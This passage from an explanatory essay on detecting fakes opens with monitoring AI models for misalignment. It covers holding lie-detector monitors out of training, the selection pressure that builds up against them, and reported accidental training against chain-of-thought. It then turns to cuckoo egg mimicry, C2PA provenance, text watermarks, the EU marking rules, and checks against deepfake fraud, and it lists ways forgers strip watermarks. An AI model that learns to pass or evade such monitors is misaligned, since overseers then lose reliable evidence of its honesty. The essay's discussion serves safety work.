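A second test that is just as good and makes independent mistakes would raise the 50% to 90%. But the two tests' mistakes may not be independent, since von Klinski and colleagues found that many lie detectors use the same shortcuts.

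The method is expensive because the company has to train several models to get one that passes. With one test, only 18% of models pass, so it has to train between five and six on average. With two tests, it has to train about 11. The method also fails if too few of the company's ideas work. If 1% of them work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter on the essay adds that the ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case discarding one model and trying the next idea helps much less.

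The larger drawback of keeping a monitor out of training is that a failed test gives the company a reason to discard a model but does not make the next one more honest. If engineers study the failures to decide what to try next, they learn more, but they also begin to select models for passing the test. This selection pressure is weaker than training directly on the monitor's score, but it grows with every attempt.

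*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, argues that some measures are better used in training and others held in reserve. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also argues that developing remedies by testing, or even training, against detectors can be useful, especially if the detectors are robust. A company with several monitors could use some for training and keep the rest for the final test. The reserved monitors would be of little use if they made the same mistakes as the others, so they should differ from them as much as possible in design and training data.

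Keeping a monitor separate from training is also hard. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company accidentally rewarded or penalised some models for the content of their chains of thought during training. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, but it could not rule out effects that are difficult to measure, and it still aims to keep such grading out of training. Anthropic has made similar mistakes more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which warns that such accidents can make a company's safety tests seriously misleading.

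## Can marking or outside checks replace the search for fakes?

Cuckoos and some other birds lay their eggs in other species' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Many hosts look for the foreign egg and throw it out, much as a detector looks for fakes. Some have also evolved eggs that are hard to mimic. People are trying something similar when they sign genuine photographs. AI companies have also begun to mark what their generators produce.

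In the 1980s, Nick Davies and Michael Brooke tested whether cuckoos are why birds reject eggs by putting model eggs into the nests of many species. Species that cuckoos can use as hosts often threw out eggs unlike their own, while species that cuckoos can't use, such as those that feed their chicks on seeds, mostly kept them. Cuckoos have adapted in turn. *Egg Spots Are Important Cues for Egg Recognition in Barn Swallows* reports that at least 60% of cuckoo eggs mimic those of one or more hosts.

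A cuckoo can copy a host's egg most easily if all females of the host species lay the same kind. In some species, each female instead lays eggs with her own pattern, called a signature, all her life. In 2014, Mary Stoddard, Rebecca Kilner and Christopher Town used image-recognition software to compare egg patterns and found that the hosts facing the best cuckoo forgeries had the most recognisable signatures.

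A signature works best if a female's eggs closely resemble each other and differ from her neighbours' eggs. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (Caves, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) found that hosts tend to improve one or the other. It also helps if a pattern's features vary independently. Suppose eggs are blue or white and have large or small spots. If all blue eggs have large spots and all white ones have small spots, there are only two kinds to copy, but if colour and spot size vary independently, there are four. *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures* (Caves, Stevens and colleagues, 2015) measured nine features of colour, pattern and brightness and found that the signatures of parasitised species contain more information in this sense.

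Hosts also seem to look at useful features. Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens studied the cuckoo finch, an African parasite, and its hosts. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* reports their finding that differences in colour, marking size and how the markings are spread over the egg all helped predict which eggs the hosts would reject.

### A defence against nearly perfect copies

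Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, studied a parasite that mimics its host's eggs even more closely. In Zambia, the African cuckoo lays in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo, and its eggs vary as much as the drongo's do. A statistical classifier sorting single eggs by species correctly identified only 65% of the cuckoo eggs and 67% of the drongo eggs. In a similar test on the cuckoo finch and one of its hosts, 87% of the finch eggs and 73% of the host eggs were correctly identified.

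A drongo has an easier task than the classifier because she only has to decide whether an egg matches her own. In 114 nests, the researchers replaced one egg with another drongo's egg, usually one that looked similar. The birds rejected 76 of these. The overall difference in pattern predicted their choices best, and no single feature explained them well.

Lund and colleagues used these results to simulate 1,000 cases in which a random cuckoo lays in a random drongo's nest. They estimate that the drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. If every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, the estimate would be 35.9%. The figures are uncertain because they rest on 28 cuckoo eggs and a model that explains about 30% of the variation in the drongos' responses, but the gap between the two estimates is large.

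For detectors, a reliable sample of genuine material can matter more than knowing what fakes look like. A bank that has recordings of a customer's voice, or a teacher who has seen a student write in class, is more like the drongo than the classifier, because each has genuine material to compare with a suspected fake.

But signatures have not ended the race between drongos and cuckoos. The researchers found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of drongo nests, and African cuckoos are still fairly common. They estimate that a female cuckoo produces only one fledgling every four years, but she may live long enough for that to be enough.

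### When it pays to accept a forgery

In 6 of the 114 drongo nests, the birds rejected one of their own eggs, and in four of those they kept the foreign egg.

Suppose that a bird finds a slightly odd egg, which is foreign with probability P. Raising a parasite would cost her B of her own young, and throwing out a good egg would cost her C. Rejecting the egg pays if P × B is more than (1 − P) × C, which means that

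P > C / (B + C).

If a bird would lose three young by accepting a parasite's egg and one by rejecting her own, she should reject an egg only if it is more than 25% likely to be foreign. This limit is her acceptance threshold.

P depends on how common parasites are. Suppose that such odd eggs turn up in half of all parasitised nests and in a tenth of the others:

- If 17.3% of nests are parasitised, as among the drongos, P is 51% and the bird should reject the egg.
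- If 3% are parasitised, P is 13% and she should keep it.
- The break-even point is a parasitism rate of about 6%.

A host can be right to tolerate some forgeries while parasites are rare, and so can a platform where fakes are so rare that most flags are wrong. This gives forgers some protection, but they lose it if they become common enough to make stricter checks worthwhile.

### Signing genuine files

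The closest human counterpart to an egg signature is a provenance record, signed data attached to a file to document where it came from and how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records are also called Content Credentials.

A camera that supports the standard computes a short digital fingerprint of each photograph and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone changes the photograph, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one. A cuckoo can get closer to a drongo's pattern over many generations, but making a fake more realistic doesn't help a forger produce a valid signature.

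But every drongo egg has its owner's pattern, while most genuine photographs have no provenance record. If 5% of genuine photographs had one, a platform that treated every photograph without a record as fake would have a false positive rate of 95%. A missing record is suspicious only where every photograph is supposed to have one, for example at a newspaper that gives all its photographers signing cameras.

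C2PA, the group behind the standard, had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. That figure doesn't measure how many of the pictures people see online still have a valid record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that records can disappear when people upload a file, resize it, convert it to another format or take a screenshot.

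Even an intact provenance record proves only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A camera that signs its photos can photograph a fake on a screen, and someone who steals a signing key can sign anything. With provenance records, the contest therefore depends less on how realistic a fake is and more on how secure the keys and devices are, where the defender has a better chance.

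AI companies also use the standard to sign their own output as synthetic. OpenAI has done this for images since 2024. The signed record can help people find out where a picture came from, but anyone who wants to deceive them can remove it.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. The generator has to add it, so watermarking works only if the generator's developer cooperates. Cuckoos and their hosts have no close counterpart to this, since hosts would tend to reject eggs marked as foreign, and cuckoos that laid them would leave few descendants.

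Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method for watermarking text. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, such as "grey" and "overcast" for a cold day. Normally it picks one using a random number, but a watermarked model picks using a secret key and the preceding few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the words match it. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Google has used SynthID to watermark Gemini's text since that year, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*.

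To see how the test works in simplified form, suppose the model has two equally good words to choose from. The key and the preceding words give each word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The model picks the word with the higher score, or either one if the scores are equal. It therefore picks a word with a score of 1 three times out of four, because both words score 0 only a quarter of the time. A writer who doesn't know the key does so half the time.

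Over 100 such choices, marked text therefore gets about 75 points on average and other text about 50. If the detector flags texts that get at least 65 points, it rarely makes a mistake. Shorter texts are much harder:

| Free choices in the text | Points needed for a flag | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 50 | 36 | 0.1% | 75% |
| 100 | 65 | 0.2% | 99% |

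These false positive rates are calculated from probability, so they don't depend on a sample of human writing. Anyone who has never used the model scores about 50 out of 100, including non-native speakers, so a watermark test avoids the bias against them that early text detectors had. The test also works on a new model, as long as its developer keeps using a key that the detector has. For someone with the key, the total variation distance between marked and human text stays large even if the model writes exactly like a person.

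Editing weakens the mark. If someone replaces a third of the 100 words with their own, the average falls from 75 to about 67 points, and the detector catches roughly 70% of such texts instead of 99%. In practice the loss is greater, because each changed word also affects the check on the words that follow it. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, but that a full rewrite will. The mark is also weaker in code and factual passages, where the model often has only one correct option.

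A watermark shows that a model was involved but not how much it contributed. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press releases written by people could be marked as AI because somebody used Claude to tidy, translate or format them. This is a real problem for translations, in which Claude chooses every word, but less so for proofreading, since a few corrected commas can carry little of the watermark.

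*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that two of the experts who led the drafting of the EU's marking code reject some critics' argument that watermarks must make a model's writing worse. One of them, Kalina Bontcheva, says that quality suffers only in very short texts. Google also found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers.

### What people can check today

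Google opened its SynthID checking site to everyone on October 7, 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). People can upload pictures, videos and audio files. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, and support for Apple is due to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

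Google's site can't recognise fakes made with AI from companies that aren't its partners. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) uploaded a picture made with Grok, whose developer is not a partner. The site reported that it had found no SynthID mark and that a partner's AI was unlikely to have made the picture, but that another company's might have. That answer is correct, but Novak worries that many people will conclude from the missing watermark that the picture is real.

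Other checkers cover even less:

- OpenAI's public tool looks for C2PA records and SynthID marks in images, audio files and PDFs, but OpenAI says that it detects only content from the company's own tools. If it finds no mark, it draws no firm conclusion.
- Anthropic has a free checker for the signed records in files. Its text watermark detector is still in private preview, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, news media, researchers and educational organisations are among those that can apply to use it.

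A school could apply for access to Anthropic's detector, but a positive result would show only that Claude had probably worked on the essay, and a negative result would not rule out the use of another chatbot.

The share of AI images that carry a mark can also overstate protection against fraud. Suppose companies that mark their images make 80% of all AI images but only 20% of those used for fraud. A checker that recognises 95% of marked images would then catch 76% of all AI images but only 19% of the fraudulent ones.

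### The European marking rules

Most companies have little reason of their own to mark everything they generate, and European law now gives them one. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. The rules have taken effect in stages:

- They have applied to new systems since August 2, 2026.
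- Systems that were already on the market had until December 2, 2026, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).
- By February 2, 2027, companies that follow the EU's code of practice must make their watermark checkers work together, so that people don't have to try them one by one.

The code is voluntary, but signing it is probably the easiest way to show compliance, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Signatories must generally use at least two kinds of mark, such as a signed record and a watermark, because no single method is good enough. Free-form text needs only one, and texts of under 200 tokens (about 150 words) are exempt from watermarking. Signatories must also offer a way to check for their marks, usually for free. A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3%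 of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

By November 18, 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, and 103 of them had signed the part on marking, according to the European Commission. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the law. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page says that the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, which is slow compared with how often new generators appear.

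The effects already reach beyond Europe. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it cannot reliably limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI, by contrast, announced in October that it was extending its marking to text in the EU.

### What marking leaves for detectors

Marks will probably settle many ordinary cases, such as a student who hands in a chatbot's answer unchanged or a user who shares an AI picture without knowing what it is. Determined forgers have several ways around them:

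- They can run a downloadable model on their own computer and switch off the marking, and no law can recall the copies that people already have.
- They can use a service whose developer does not mark its output.
- They can damage or remove a mark, although this is harder for some watermarks than for attached records.
- They can put an AI mark on genuine material, for example by passing a real photograph through an AI editing tool. A politician could then use the mark to dismiss the picture as fake.

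Watermarks therefore renew an older contest, as developers try to make marks that survive editing and some users look for edits that remove them. This could become true coevolution, because each side has a reason to respond to the other.

Marking also lowers the share of an ordinary detector's flags that are right, because it leaves fewer fakes to find. On the earlier platform, with 100 fakes among 10,000 items, 15% of flags were right. If marks reveal 80 of the fakes, only 20 remain for the detector. With the same error rates, it catches 18 of them and still wrongly flags 495 genuine items, so only 3.5% of its flags are right. The platform as a whole would still be better off. The remaining fakes would also tend to come from private or modified generators, for which developers have the least training data.

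### Checks that don't depend on the recording

A company can also stop fraud without finding out whether a voice or face is synthetic. If a caller who sounds like the boss asks for an urgent transfer, an employee can hang up and call the boss on a number the company already has. A better voice generator doesn't help the fraudster, because the second call goes to the real boss.

Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* describes two known cases:

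- In 2019, criminals cloned the voice of a chief executive and got a manager at a British energy company to send €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. A follow-up call aroused suspicion.
- In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.5 million after a video conference with synthetic colleagues. The fraud came to light weeks later when the company reconciled its accounts.

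Automated detectors played no part in either case, or in the attempted Ferrari fraud mentioned earlier. Only the Ferrari check, a personal question, stopped the fraud before money moved, so the cases are better evidence that people fell for fakes than that companies' procedures work. The sample is also biased, because a call that a detector blocks rarely makes the news. The stronger argument for calling back is that the fraudster controls the incoming call but usually not the phone number in the company's records.

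Calling back to check a payment request is justified at a much lower level of suspicion than throwing an egg out of a nest. Calling back a genuine boss takes only a few minutes, while throwing out a good egg destroys it. If the call costs €10 of working time and would prevent a loss of €220,000, it is worth making whenever the chance of fraud is above one in 22,000. A company can therefore require a call back for every large transfer, without first deciding which calls sound suspicious.

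Calling back can also fail. A criminal may have taken over the real phone line, changed the number in the records or found an accomplice in the company. Perhaps more often, the caller will persuade the employee that there is no time to call back. A personal question is an even weaker check, because the answer may be in a stolen email or on social media. A more realistic voice doesn't make most of these attacks easier. Fraudsters and defenders still compete over access and persuasion, but the fraudster has to do more work for each victim.

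In 2026, researchers at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, proposed software that would judge the conversation as well as the recording. Help Net Security summarises the idea as three questions. Does the request fit the speaker's authority and the way such decisions are normally made? Does the conversation flow naturally, or does the caller seem scripted and evasive? Does the caller combine urgency, appeals to authority and other kinds of pressure?

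The evidence for this is still limited. Most of the signals come from research on written fraud, such as phishing emails, and the researchers describe their framework as largely a plan for future work. Live audio and video remain an open problem. A real boss in a hurry may also sound abrupt and demanding, and nobody has yet shown how many false alarms this would cause.

Unlike calling back, the proposal is another detector. It looks for suspicious behaviour instead of suspicious pixels, and generators can adapt to it. The researchers accept that a caller who imitates normal conversation well enough would leave no behavioural signal. Language models are already good at conversation, so this approach may gain some time but is unlikely to end the race between generators and detectors.

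Outside checks work best when there is someone to ask. A teacher can question a student about an essay to find out whether the student understands it, although a student who learned the chatbot's text thoroughly might pass. A journalist can check a video from an anonymous account by looking for witnesses or other footage of the event, but this may take days, and by then millions of people may have seen it. A platform that has to decide on a million uploads within seconds can't do either, so it will still need detectors for unmarked content.
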